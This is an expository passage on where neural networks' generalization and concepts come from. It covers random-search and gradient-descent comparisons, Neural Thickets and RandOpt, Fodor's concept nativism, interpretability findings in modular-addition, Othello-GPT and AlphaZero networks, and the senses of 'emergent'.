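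Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argued that the comparison had also put gradient descent at a disadvantage. Both methods drew their weights from between −1 and 1, a range that is large for starting values in training. A network with large weights gives extreme outputs, so once it classifies the training examples correctly, its error is almost zero, the slopes are almost flat and gradient descent nearly stops. At that point the network may barely separate the two classes. Guess and Check does not have this problem, because scaling a layer's weights up or down does not change which class the network picks.

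The researchers trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that people normally use, gradient descent rose to 96.3% while Guess and Check stayed about the same. When the researchers started gradient descent from networks that Guess and Check had found, it improved almost all of them.

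This is strong evidence that gradient descent has a helpful bias of its own, at least with very few training examples. But 83% is much better than the 50% that a random function would get. The architecture must be responsible for that difference, because Guess and Check uses only the architecture and the training labels, and the labels alone provide no information about new images.

Network size matters too, though researchers have found different effects. Peleg and Hein found that widening networks (adding units to each layer) helped gradient descent but made little difference to Guess and Check, while adding layers made Guess and Check worse. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simpler kind of model that fills in the missing entries of a table by multiplying layers of weights together. They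 proved that in this model Guess and Check gets worse with width, eventually doing no better than chance, and improves with depth. The two studies used different models and kinds of data, so both can be right, but they make it hard to generalize about large networks.

### How the comparison changes with more data

All the Guess and Check experiments used tiny training sets, because the procedure soon becomes impossible as the set grows. With ten classes of image, a random function matches all the labels in a set of 30 images about once in 10³⁰ tries. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) found a way to estimate what random sampling would produce without doing the sampling. They used small networks whose weights were each +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks was finite.

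Their method, borrowed from statistical physics, moves from one network to another by flipping a few weights at a time. It records how often it has reached each combination of training accuracy and test accuracy, and is more likely to make moves toward combinations it has reached less often. Once it reaches all the combinations about equally often, the correction needed to even out the visits shows how common each combination is among all possible networks. The researchers could then look at only the networks that fit every training image and find the most common test accuracy among them. Some runs took more than 600 hours.

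For their basic network, trained to recognize all ten handwritten digits, the results were as follows:

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30 for all three networks the researchers tried, both on digits and on pictures of clothing. But for a deeper network on digits, it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues think the overall trend explains why earlier studies disagreed, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images and work supporting the volume hypothesis used many more.

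A calculation shows why data would have this effect. A network that classifies 90% of new images correctly will fit *n* training images with probability 0.9ⁿ, and one that classifies 60% correctly will fit them with probability 0.6ⁿ. Among the networks that fit, each extra image therefore multiplies the ratio of better networks to worse ones by 1.5. Even if the worse networks outnumber the better ones by a million to one at first, about 34 images make the two equally common among the networks that fit. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured something similar in networks trained by gradient descent. As they added data, good solutions that had taken up relatively little room took up relatively more.

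More data therefore makes a random fit better but much harder to find. In the calculation, only 3% of the better networks fit all 34 images. Pakman and colleagues estimated how good the fitting networks would be, and with 600 images nobody could have found one by guessing. Their networks were small, with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, and gradient descent still did 5 to 14 points better at the largest size they tried.

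### Random networks are not random functions

Guess and Check can beat a coin toss on new images because drawing weights at random is very different from drawing functions at random. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues showed this in *Neural Redshift* (2024) by studying untrained networks. They gave each network random weights and ran it on a grid of points, using each point's two coordinates as inputs. They then plotted each output as a shade of grey to make a picture of the network's function. A simple function gives broad, smooth regions, while a complicated one looks more like static. They measured complexity in several ways, including how rapidly the shades varied and how much the list of outputs could be compressed.

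Nearly all networks built from ReLUs, the common units that turn negative values into zero, computed simple functions. Adding layers or making the weights larger did not change this. Such networks can represent complicated functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights, which random draws are very unlikely to produce.

With units based on sine waves or the S-shaped tanh function, by contrast, complexity rose sharply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger. The researchers also built a network with no preference for low frequencies over high ones. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new data. So the preference for simplicity depends on particular components, which suit many real problems but not all. Teney and colleagues found that designs favouring more complex functions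 could do better on tasks such as modular arithmetic, where numbers start again from zero after a fixed limit.

Simple functions are so common partly because they leave many weights free to vary. Suppose each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, and a unit has 20 incoming weights and one outgoing weight. If the outgoing weight is 0, the unit has no effect, so all 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) combinations of its incoming weights give the same network function. A function that needs every unit lacks this freedom. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of redundancy to prove that random networks that fit the data tend to generalize when a narrower network could have produced the labels.

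Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the proof to deep networks whose weights can take any value within a range. Suppose the network has width *W* and depth *D*, and a smaller one with width *w* and depth *d* is enough to explain the data. If someone picks a network at random from all those that fit *n* examples, its error on new examples is, with high probability, at most about

(*w* × *d* × *W* × *D*) / *n*

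leaving out constants and logarithms. The bound is lower when the smaller network is lower in width or depth, even though the method of choosing makes no attempt to find a simple solution. Madhow and Wang point out that nobody could feasibly run this method. Their theorem explains why a typical fitting network can be good, but a search would still have to find one.

### Neural Thickets

Random search is more likely to succeed if it starts near something that already works. In March 2026, Gan and Isola reported in *Neural Thickets* that small random changes to the weights of a large pretrained language model often improve its performance on a particular task. They called a neighbourhood of weights full of such improvements a thicket.

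To measure how common the improvements are, they defined solution density:

δ(*m*) = probability that *s*(*θ* + *ε*) ≥ *s*(*θ*) + *m*

Here *θ* is the list of pretrained weights, *s* is the model's score on a task, and *m* is the improvement required. The list *ε* has one random number for each weight, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in these measurements. Solution density is therefore the share *p* from the arithmetic of blind search, calculated only for weights close to those of one model.

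Gan and Isola made random changes to Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights, and measured the share of changes that left a model performing at least as well as the original. That share rose steadily with model size. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, it rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. Most of the improved models were specialists, and a change that helped with one task often made the model worse at others.

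RandOpt is a training method based on this finding. It makes *N* copies of the model, typically 5,000, and adds different random numbers to the weights of each. It scores every copy on about 200 examples of a task and keeps the best *K*, typically 50. When given a new question, all 50 copies answer it, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. RandOpt never computes a gradient, and no copy depends on the results of another.

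They tested RandOpt on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using tasks in maths, programming, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order. They compared it with two widely used reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, and with evolution strategies, which combine the scores of many random changes into one step and then repeat. All the methods used the same amount of computation for training. A selection of the results, in percent correct, shows how much they varied:

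| Model and task | Untouched | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B base, programming | 29.1 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 40.5 |

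RandOpt matched or beat the other methods in most cases, but the comparison favoured it because it used 50 answers to each question and they used one. When Gan and Isola added voting to the other methods, the accuracy of those methods on Countdown with the OLMo model rose to about 79%. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) highlights how much RandOpt depends on voting. On a set of competition maths problems, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model scored 43.2% before any changes, 48.5% with the best single copy and 59.7% with 50 copies voting.

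Some of the improvement was also superficial. The marking program for GSM8K counted a correct number as wrong if the model did not put it in the required place. For the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, Gan and Isola found that 19.0% of all test questions were newly marked correct because of better formatting, and 12.3% because the model solved problems that the original had got wrong. Formatting therefore accounted for about three-fifths of the newly accepted answers, and for a large part of GRPO's improvement.

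Researchers also dispute whether the improved copies are really specialists hidden among the nearby weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, but matched most of them by adding fixed random amounts to the model's output scores instead of changing its weights. Voting over repeated answers from the unmodified OLMo model also did at least as well as RandOpt on two of seven tasks, including Countdown, where it scored 92.1% against RandOpt's 91.7%. The gains are therefore weaker evidence about the structure of the neighbourhood than Gan and Isola first suggested.

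Random search also takes a lot of computation to exploit a thicket. Cendra and colleagues calculate that scoring 5,000 copies on 200 questions means generating a million answers. They tried Bayesian optimization, which uses the scores so far to predict which change to try next. With 200 tries, it found a single model as good as or better than the best of RandOpt's 1,000 in most of the settings they tested. On Countdown with the smallest Qwen model, it raised the score from 0.4% to 9.3%, while RandOpt reached 6.8%.

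On the competition maths problems, the better search method, Bayesian optimization, found changes that scored higher on the questions used for selection, but the chosen models did slightly worse than the original on new questions. Few real improvements were available close to the original model, so the search mostly found changes that happened to suit the selection questions. As with Sims's falling creatures, more effective search also made it easier to satisfy parts of the test that nobody cared about.

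Pretraining is essential to these results. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to models that had not been pretrained, it scored close to zero at every size. It also failed to improve GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They reproduced the pattern in a simple network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without pretraining, none of the random changes they tried made the network predict a straight line well. After pretraining on a mixture of lines and various waves, some changes did. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already so good that changes could not help. A thicket seems to need varied pretraining, but Gan and Isola say they cannot yet explain exactly when or why one forms in a large model.

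### Where the guidance sits

In the evolutionary examples, most of the guidance comes from the fitness function. Samuel's argument is strongest here because a person writes that function, although the person may not realize what it rewards.

Guess and Check accepts any network that fits the training labels. The architecture steers the search toward networks that also work on new images. Designers choose the architecture, but they don't necessarily specify its preference for simple functions. Teney and colleagues note that the success of ReLUs is usually explained by how they improve gradient descent in deep networks. If people adopted ReLUs for that reason, the preference for simplicity that came with them was unintended.

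Nearly all the guidance in RandOpt comes from pretraining, where gradient descent shaped the weights to predict text. Choosing the best of 5,000 copies takes about 12 bits of information, less than it takes to store two letters of ordinary computer text. The equivalent figure for Pythia, a much smaller model than any that RandOpt improved, was over a billion bits. Twelve bits are enough to select a useful variation on what a model already does, but too few to specify how to do arithmetic.

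A pretrained model can also guide a search that runs outside it. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), a language model proposes short programs that might explain a set of examples, and a separate checker runs them and selects the one with the lowest error on held-out examples. The same checker could test programs made of random characters, but almost none of them would explain the examples.

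## How networks form concepts that nobody named

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that all learning is a search among candidates that the learner had from the start, and that nobody can therefore learn a new concept. If he was right, training can only select a concept that a neural network's structure already allowed, and cannot give the network a new one.

*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) sets out three versions of Fodor's argument. In the kind of experiment Fodor had in mind, a person looks at objects that differ in shape, colour and size, hears that some of them are "daxes", and works out that a dax is anything small or red. Fodor thought the only rational way to do this was to form hypotheses and test them against the examples. Someone who tests the hypothesis that daxes are the small or red things must already be able to think "small or red". The examples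 change how strongly the person believes the hypothesis, but they cannot supply the concept it uses.

In 1975 Fodor concluded that learning never lets a mind express something it could not express before. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to the fact that no Python program can extend what Python can express. In 1981 Fodor added that hardly any single-word concepts break down into simpler ones, so nearly all of them must be innate, including "carburetor". He admitted that he was not convinced himself. By 2008 he held that nobody can learn even a compound concept such as "green or triangular". He allowed that people might acquire concepts in other ways, for instance through a bump on the head, but he would not call that learning, because the bump is not evidence for the concept.

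Rule and Piantadosi point out that the argument also covers neural networks. A network's structure fixes the set of functions it could compute, and training only determines which one it computes. This is a stronger form of Samuel's position, since it would hold even if the designers did not know what the set contained. Judging it requires looking at what changes inside a network during training.

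### How errors at the output change the middle

Training gives a network's middle units no targets of their own. Corrections reach them anyway, because a weight that leads into a middle unit affects the error through everything that depends on that unit:

slope = input × (sum over the outputs of: outgoing weight × slope of the error with that output)

Suppose a network receives the number of adults and the number of children on a trip, and has to give the price of the tickets (3 coins a head) and the number of sandwiches (2 a head). It has a single middle unit, which computes

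h = *u*₁ × adults + *u*₂ × children

and it multiplies h by *v*₁ to get the price and by *v*₂ to get the sandwiches. With one adult and no children, the correct answers are 3 and 2. If *u*₁, *v*₁ and *v*₂ all start at 1, both answers are 1 and the squared errors add up to 5. The slope for *u*₁ is 1 × (1 × (−4) + 1 × (−2)) = −6, so training raises *u*₁. Both outputs contribute to the correction because both need a larger h.

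The error can reach zero on every trip only if *u*₁ equals *u*₂, and then h is proportional to the total number of people. No example included a headcount. The network learned to represent it because it was useful for both answers, and training strengthens any variable that lowers the error, whether or not anyone has named it.

A network with more middle units can also solve the task in other ways, such as working out each answer separately, so its inductive bias affects which variables form. One common source of such bias is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so favours solutions that work with small weights.

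### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a small network that had learned modular addition. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network was a single-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models. Each number was entered as a separate symbol, and nothing about the symbols indicated that 5 comes between 4 and 6. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized these, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also became almost perfect on the remaining pairs.

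They found that the network had arranged the numbers around circles and was adding them by rotation. Someone who works out what time it will be seven hours after eight o'clock does much the same. The network turned each number *a* into the cosine and sine of an angle, *wa*, where *w* is the angle between one number and the next. It then combined two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

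cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally it gave every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

On a 12-hour clock, *w* is 30°. 8 is at 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.866, and 7 is at 210°, with cosine −0.866 and sine −0.5. The first identity gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, the position of 3. The answer 3 therefore scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87 and 9 scores −1.

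If the 113 numbers were in order around one circle, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, nearly a tie. The network avoided this by using five circles at once, with consecutive numbers spaced 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn apart, depending on the circle. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

Nanda and colleagues found several kinds of evidence that the network works this way. Its output layer draws on ten combinations of middle-layer activity, one cosine and one sine for each circle, and the identities account for 93% to 98% of the variation in each combination. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, its error became much larger, but removing every frequency except those five reduced the error by 70%. When they erased the ten combinations from the middle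 layer, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

The researchers gave the networks the answer to every training pair, but they did not specify circles, angles or cosines. They also chose to use weight decay. Without it, or some similar pressure towards simpler solutions, their networks went on memorizing and never generalized.

Networks do not always learn this solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* summarizes later work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums. But circles also appear in other kinds of systems. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise, learned modular addition on pictures. It too represented the pictures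 by periodic features, which it combined using the trigonometric identities.

### A board reconstructed from moves

In modular addition the training labels define the sum, but Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, studied a variable that the training data never mentioned, the colour of each disc in the board game Othello. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on records of games. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Which moves are legal therefore depends on the colour of every disc, which may have changed many times.

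Othello-GPT received only lists of moves, written with 60 symbols, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The lists did not indicate that the symbols stood for squares, which squares were neighbours, or that there were discs and two players. Li and colleagues trained one version on championship games, of which they had about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. Before training, 93% of the model's preferred next moves were illegal. After training, the figure was 5% for the championship version and 0.01% for the version trained on random games.

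Memorization could not explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when Li and colleagues excluded all games that began with one particular move from the training data, the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the board from the model's internal activity. Probes that were small neural networks got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. Simpler probes, which could only take a weighted sum of the activity, got at least 20% of squares wrong, so the researchers concluded that the model did not represent the board in a simple form.

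That conclusion depended on the labels they had chosen for their probes, which looked for black, white and empty squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a weighted sum is enough if the probe looks for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, where "mine" means belonging to whoever is about to move. This is a sensible way to represent Othello, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. The simple probes had failed because a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no fixed weighted sum can convert one description into the other.

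To find out whether the model used the board, Li and colleagues altered its activity midway through a calculation so that the probe's output changed for one chosen square. If the later layers relied on the board, the model should then predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 2,000 trials, they counted the moves that the model wrongly included or left out. Half the trials used positions that can arise in play, and the model averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. The other half used positions that no legal game can reach, so the model could not have memorized the right answers from its training games. There it averaged 0.06 errors, against 2.59 if its predictions had stayed the same.

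Sceptics object that Othello-GPT may rely on a large collection of local rules rather than a general procedure for updating a board. One rule might be that a disc has probably been flipped if somebody has just played next to it and a certain square beyond it is occupied. Thousands of these rules together could identify the state of nearly every square. Some findings fit this account. With probes of moderate size, Li and colleagues could read a square best when it had been in its current state for some time, but not for too long. A program that stored the board would be equally accurate however long a square had been in its current state. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports that a weighted-sum probe succeeds on a version of Othello-GPT with only one layer, which is presumably too shallow to replay a game move by move.

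The objection is about how the model works out the board, and it could well be right. But the interventions show that later layers use the state of each square, however the earlier layers computed it, so the state of a square counts as one of the model's concepts. Whether the model uses a patchwork of rules or a general procedure matters more for predicting its mistakes. A patchwork could fail in unusual positions that a general procedure would handle, and a low error rate on random games is weak evidence of how the model would do in positions chosen to make it fail.

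The two versions of the model had the same structure and objective, but the training data affected which squares each relied on. Li and colleagues measured how much each square contributed to a predicted move. In the version trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always just those that made the move legal. In the version trained on championship games, many others mattered as well. That version was predicting the moves of expert players, who choose them for strategic reasons that involve the whole board.

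### Chess from self-play

Samuel had to supply his checkers program with its list of features. DeepMind's AlphaZero became far stronger than any human at chess without one, though DeepMind gave it a good deal else:

| DeepMind supplied | DeepMind did not supply |
|---|---|
| The rules of chess | Records of human games |
| A format for the board, recent positions and castling rights | The values of the pieces |
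| A tree search, which explores possible moves and replies | Features such as mobility or king safety |
| A convolutional network with 20 blocks of layers | Opening theory |

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. A search uses these outputs to look ahead and produces better move probabilities than the network's own. AlphaZero uses this search to play games against itself, and training then adjusts the network to predict the search's probabilities and the final result. As the network improves, the search improves too, which produces better games for the network to learn from.

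McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, investigated which human concepts form in the network during training. They took positions from 100,000 human games and computed each concept's value with ordinary code, partly their own and partly from the chess program Stockfish. They then trained weighted-sum probes on every layer of the network at many points during a million training steps. Many concepts were hard to read until about step 32,000, then quickly became readable.

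A second test measured how well six broad concepts together predicted the network's own estimate of who would win. Material (the total value of each side's pieces) and space mattered first, at about step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter after step 8,000, but mattered a lot only from about step 32,000. The network's relative piece values approached those in beginners' books after about 128,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games between versions from different stages of training before he had seen these results. He too thought that the earliest version had only a crude grasp of material and that king safety accounted for most of the later improvement.

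AlphaZero's objective does not reward resembling a human player, so the concepts it shares with humans presumably come from the game itself, in which having more pieces helps to win. But McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts that somebody had already programmed. When they extracted patterns from the later layers without using a list of such concepts, most of the patterns remained unexplained. The network's activity also came to track Stockfish's measure of threats more closely at first, then less closely as AlphaZero grew stronger.

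The results also varied between training runs of DeepMind's design that differed only in their random starting points. Human experts consider two of Black's replies to the Ruy Lopez opening about equally good. In two runs, the network gave one of these, the Berlin defence, a probability of around 90%. In two others, it gave the Berlin less than 8% and strongly preferred the other reply. The design alone therefore does not determine which reply the network prefers.

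### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

To find concepts that people might not have, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, needed a method that did not begin with human labels. They used the lines of play that AlphaZero's search considers. In each position, they compared the network's activity along the line that the search preferred with its activity along lines that it rated lower. They then looked for a short list of weights, a concept vector, whose weighted sum of the activity was higher at every step of the preferred line. (For plans whose purpose is to avoid something, they looked for a sum that was lower.)

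This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and quirks of a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the moves a candidate concept favoured, trained it on some positions illustrating the concept, and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this training worked, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They also rejected concepts that patterns from human games could reconstruct as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates.

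Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each studied three or four. They first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, with no explanation or name for the idea behind them. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Each stage had about four puzzles per concept, and a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

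| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

One puzzle shows what such a concept can look like. The grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero's plan was to move the bishop to the same square by way of another, where it would provoke Black into advancing a pawn. That advance weakened the black king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but AlphaZero combined them in a new way. Schut and colleagues could describe each puzzle for this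 concept, but had trouble saying exactly what the puzzles had in common.

The study is better evidence that the concepts exist than that people can learn them. Schut and colleagues checked that an AI student learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. They did not run this comparison with the grandmasters, who may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers consider this possible but think players this strong already look for such moves. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Those results imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average gain is less certain than reported.

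### Marcus's objection

DeepMind described an earlier Go-playing version of the system as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing things, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. A blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and almost no *a*. DeepMind's programs had plenty of each. Programmers wrote the tree search, the board and the rules, and they chose convolutional layers, which suit Go because its patterns recur all over the board. For Go they also used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's value. They left this out for chess, where it is untrue, and Marcus points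 out that this decision required human knowledge of both games.

He also compares these programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had no rules, no tree search and no game-specific way of representing the screen. He assumes that the Atari system could not have mastered Go, and infers that the Go program owed part of its strength to the extra structure.

Marcus is right that AlphaZero was not a blank slate, and the no-free-lunch theorems show that no successful learner could start as a blank slate. But his list doesn't include piece values, king safety or queen sacrifices. The rules of chess imply that a queen is worth more than a pawn, much as the rules of arithmetic imply theorems about prime numbers, but a person or program still has to work that out. The probes found little trace of many of these concepts in the network at the start of training.

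Networks can form such concepts without all the structure that AlphaZero was given. Li and colleagues, who draw this contrast themselves, gave Othello-GPT no rules, board or search, and it still formed a representation of the board. However, it only had to find legal moves, which is much easier than winning. DeepMind's later program MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi while looking ahead with a learned model of the game, though it kept the tree search and the convolutional layers.

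Marcus could accept all this. He counts a built-in ability to learn as a form of innateness, and his main claim is that the right starting structure lets a system solve more problems. His argument rules out the idea that AlphaZero's abilities came from experience alone, but it does not show that DeepMind supplied its chess concepts.

### Readable and used

A successful probe does not by itself show that a network has formed a concept. A chess position determines whether the king is in check, so the network's input already contains that information, and the layers can only make it easier to extract. A powerful enough probe could compute the answer from the raw board, in which case its success would reveal nothing about the network. Careful studies therefore use simple probes and compare the results with those from an untrained network.

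A variable may not affect a network's output even if a simple probe can read it easily. McGrath and colleagues found a likely example in Stockfish's imbalance score, which measures how well each side's combination of pieces works together. They could read the score from early layers of AlphaZero's network but not from the last layer before the outputs, and it contributed almost nothing to predictions of the network's estimate of who would win. The network might still use it as an intermediate step in computing something else. McGrath and colleagues say that methods like theirs reveal correlations and cannot establish causes.

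The same difficulty arises in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), which studied a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. Probes detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may rely on variables that people have no words for. But the lower accuracy could also mean that the network had discarded the human concepts after using them, or kept them in a form that the probes could not detect.

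*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) retells a thought experiment about Othello-GPT. Someone playing Othello keeps hearing calls from outside that nearly always name a legal next move. The player goes outside and finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the current game. Finding the seeds is like training a successful probe. It suggests that the caller relies on them, and the player can test this by moving a seed and listening for a different call. Li and colleagues ran the equivalent test on Othello-GPT, and Nanda and colleagues ran one on a network trained to do modular addition.

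Researchers have since run tests of this kind on language models trained on ordinary text. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a circle stretched into a spiral, and add them by a rotation like the one in Nanda's network. The same year, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity that stood for Texas, which the question did not mention. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

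People had already named Texas, and the name occurs throughout the training text. But the developers had trained the model only to predict text and give good answers. They had not told it to identify the state first and then use that to find the capital. Such steps are still hard to trace, and the Anthropic researchers said their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

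### What Fodor's argument establishes

Fodor's premise about the pool of candidates holds in all three cases. The weights that map numbers to points on circles were among the possible settings of Nanda's network before training, and training did not enlarge the set of functions the network could express.

His account of learning fits less well. He assumed that a learner must state a hypothesis in order to test it, but gradient descent never tests the hypothesis that numbers are angles. It starts from random weights, which don't represent numbers as angles, and adjusts them step by step in whatever direction reduces the error. Rule and Piantadosi mention philosophers who argued that people also learn some things, such as avoiding a food or shooting a free throw, without testing hypotheses. Those philosophers did not explain how concepts could form this way, and trained networks now provide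 examples that researchers can examine weight by weight.

Gradient descent seems to qualify as learning if learning requires that the data bear on what the learner ends up with. Training on random games made Othello-GPT sensitive to the squares that determine whether a move is legal, and training on championship games made it sensitive to many more. Fodor could reply that this is acquisition without learning, like gaining a concept from a bump on the head. But a bump has no particular connection to the concept that follows it, whereas the concepts these networks form are closely connected to their training data.

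The remaining disagreement is about what it takes to have a concept. Rule and Piantadosi report that the philosopher Georges Rey, defending Fodor, conceded that what a mind can express in practice can grow, and denied only that what it can express in principle can. They reply that what a mind can express in principle may be the wrong question. Human minds can probably already express anything computable, so they have little to gain in principle, but because their memory and time are limited, learning makes a large practical difference. Rule and Piantadosi also reject the assumption that a learner either has a concept or lacks it, and propose treating possession of a concept as a matter of information.

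Only the working sense of "having" a concept helps answer what designers put into a machine. Nanda's network "had" the circles in principle before training, but in that sense it also had the solution that merely memorizes, and countless others that get every sum wrong.

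## What "emergent" means for abilities that appear during training

Researchers often call concepts like Othello-GPT's representation of the board "emergent". They also use the word for abilities, such as adding numbers, that language models have only once they are large enough or have trained for long enough. The word has at least four meanings, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

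| Sense of "emergent" | What it claims | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Not programmed | Nobody stated the ability in code, instructions or labels | What the designers wrote |
| Not predicted | Nobody could foresee it from smaller or earlier models | What people knew and measured |
| Abrupt | It went from absent to present over a small change in size or training time | How the ability formed, and how people scored it |
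| Describable by new, simpler laws | A few higher-level variables predict the behaviour, without the details of every weight | How the system is organized inside |

If a pocket calculator does nothing until its last wire is connected, it starts working abruptly, even though its designers programmed and predicted everything it does.

### Abilities that small models lack

Much of the debate goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. The paper collected dozens of examples. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. Scores on many other tests also stayed near chance as models grew, and then climbed steeply.

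Wei and colleagues inferred that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, but this does not follow from the definition. Water at 90 °C is not boiling, yet we can predict when it will by measuring its temperature. They did give a good example of a failed prediction. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings called Word in Context, even with 175 billion weights, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion weights and no major change of architecture.

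They also called these abilities unpredictable because developers had not explicitly included the tasks in pretraining. This is the "not programmed" sense of "emergent", which their examples support best. GPT-3's developers did not write rules for carrying digits, and that would be true even if its arithmetic had improved smoothly.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

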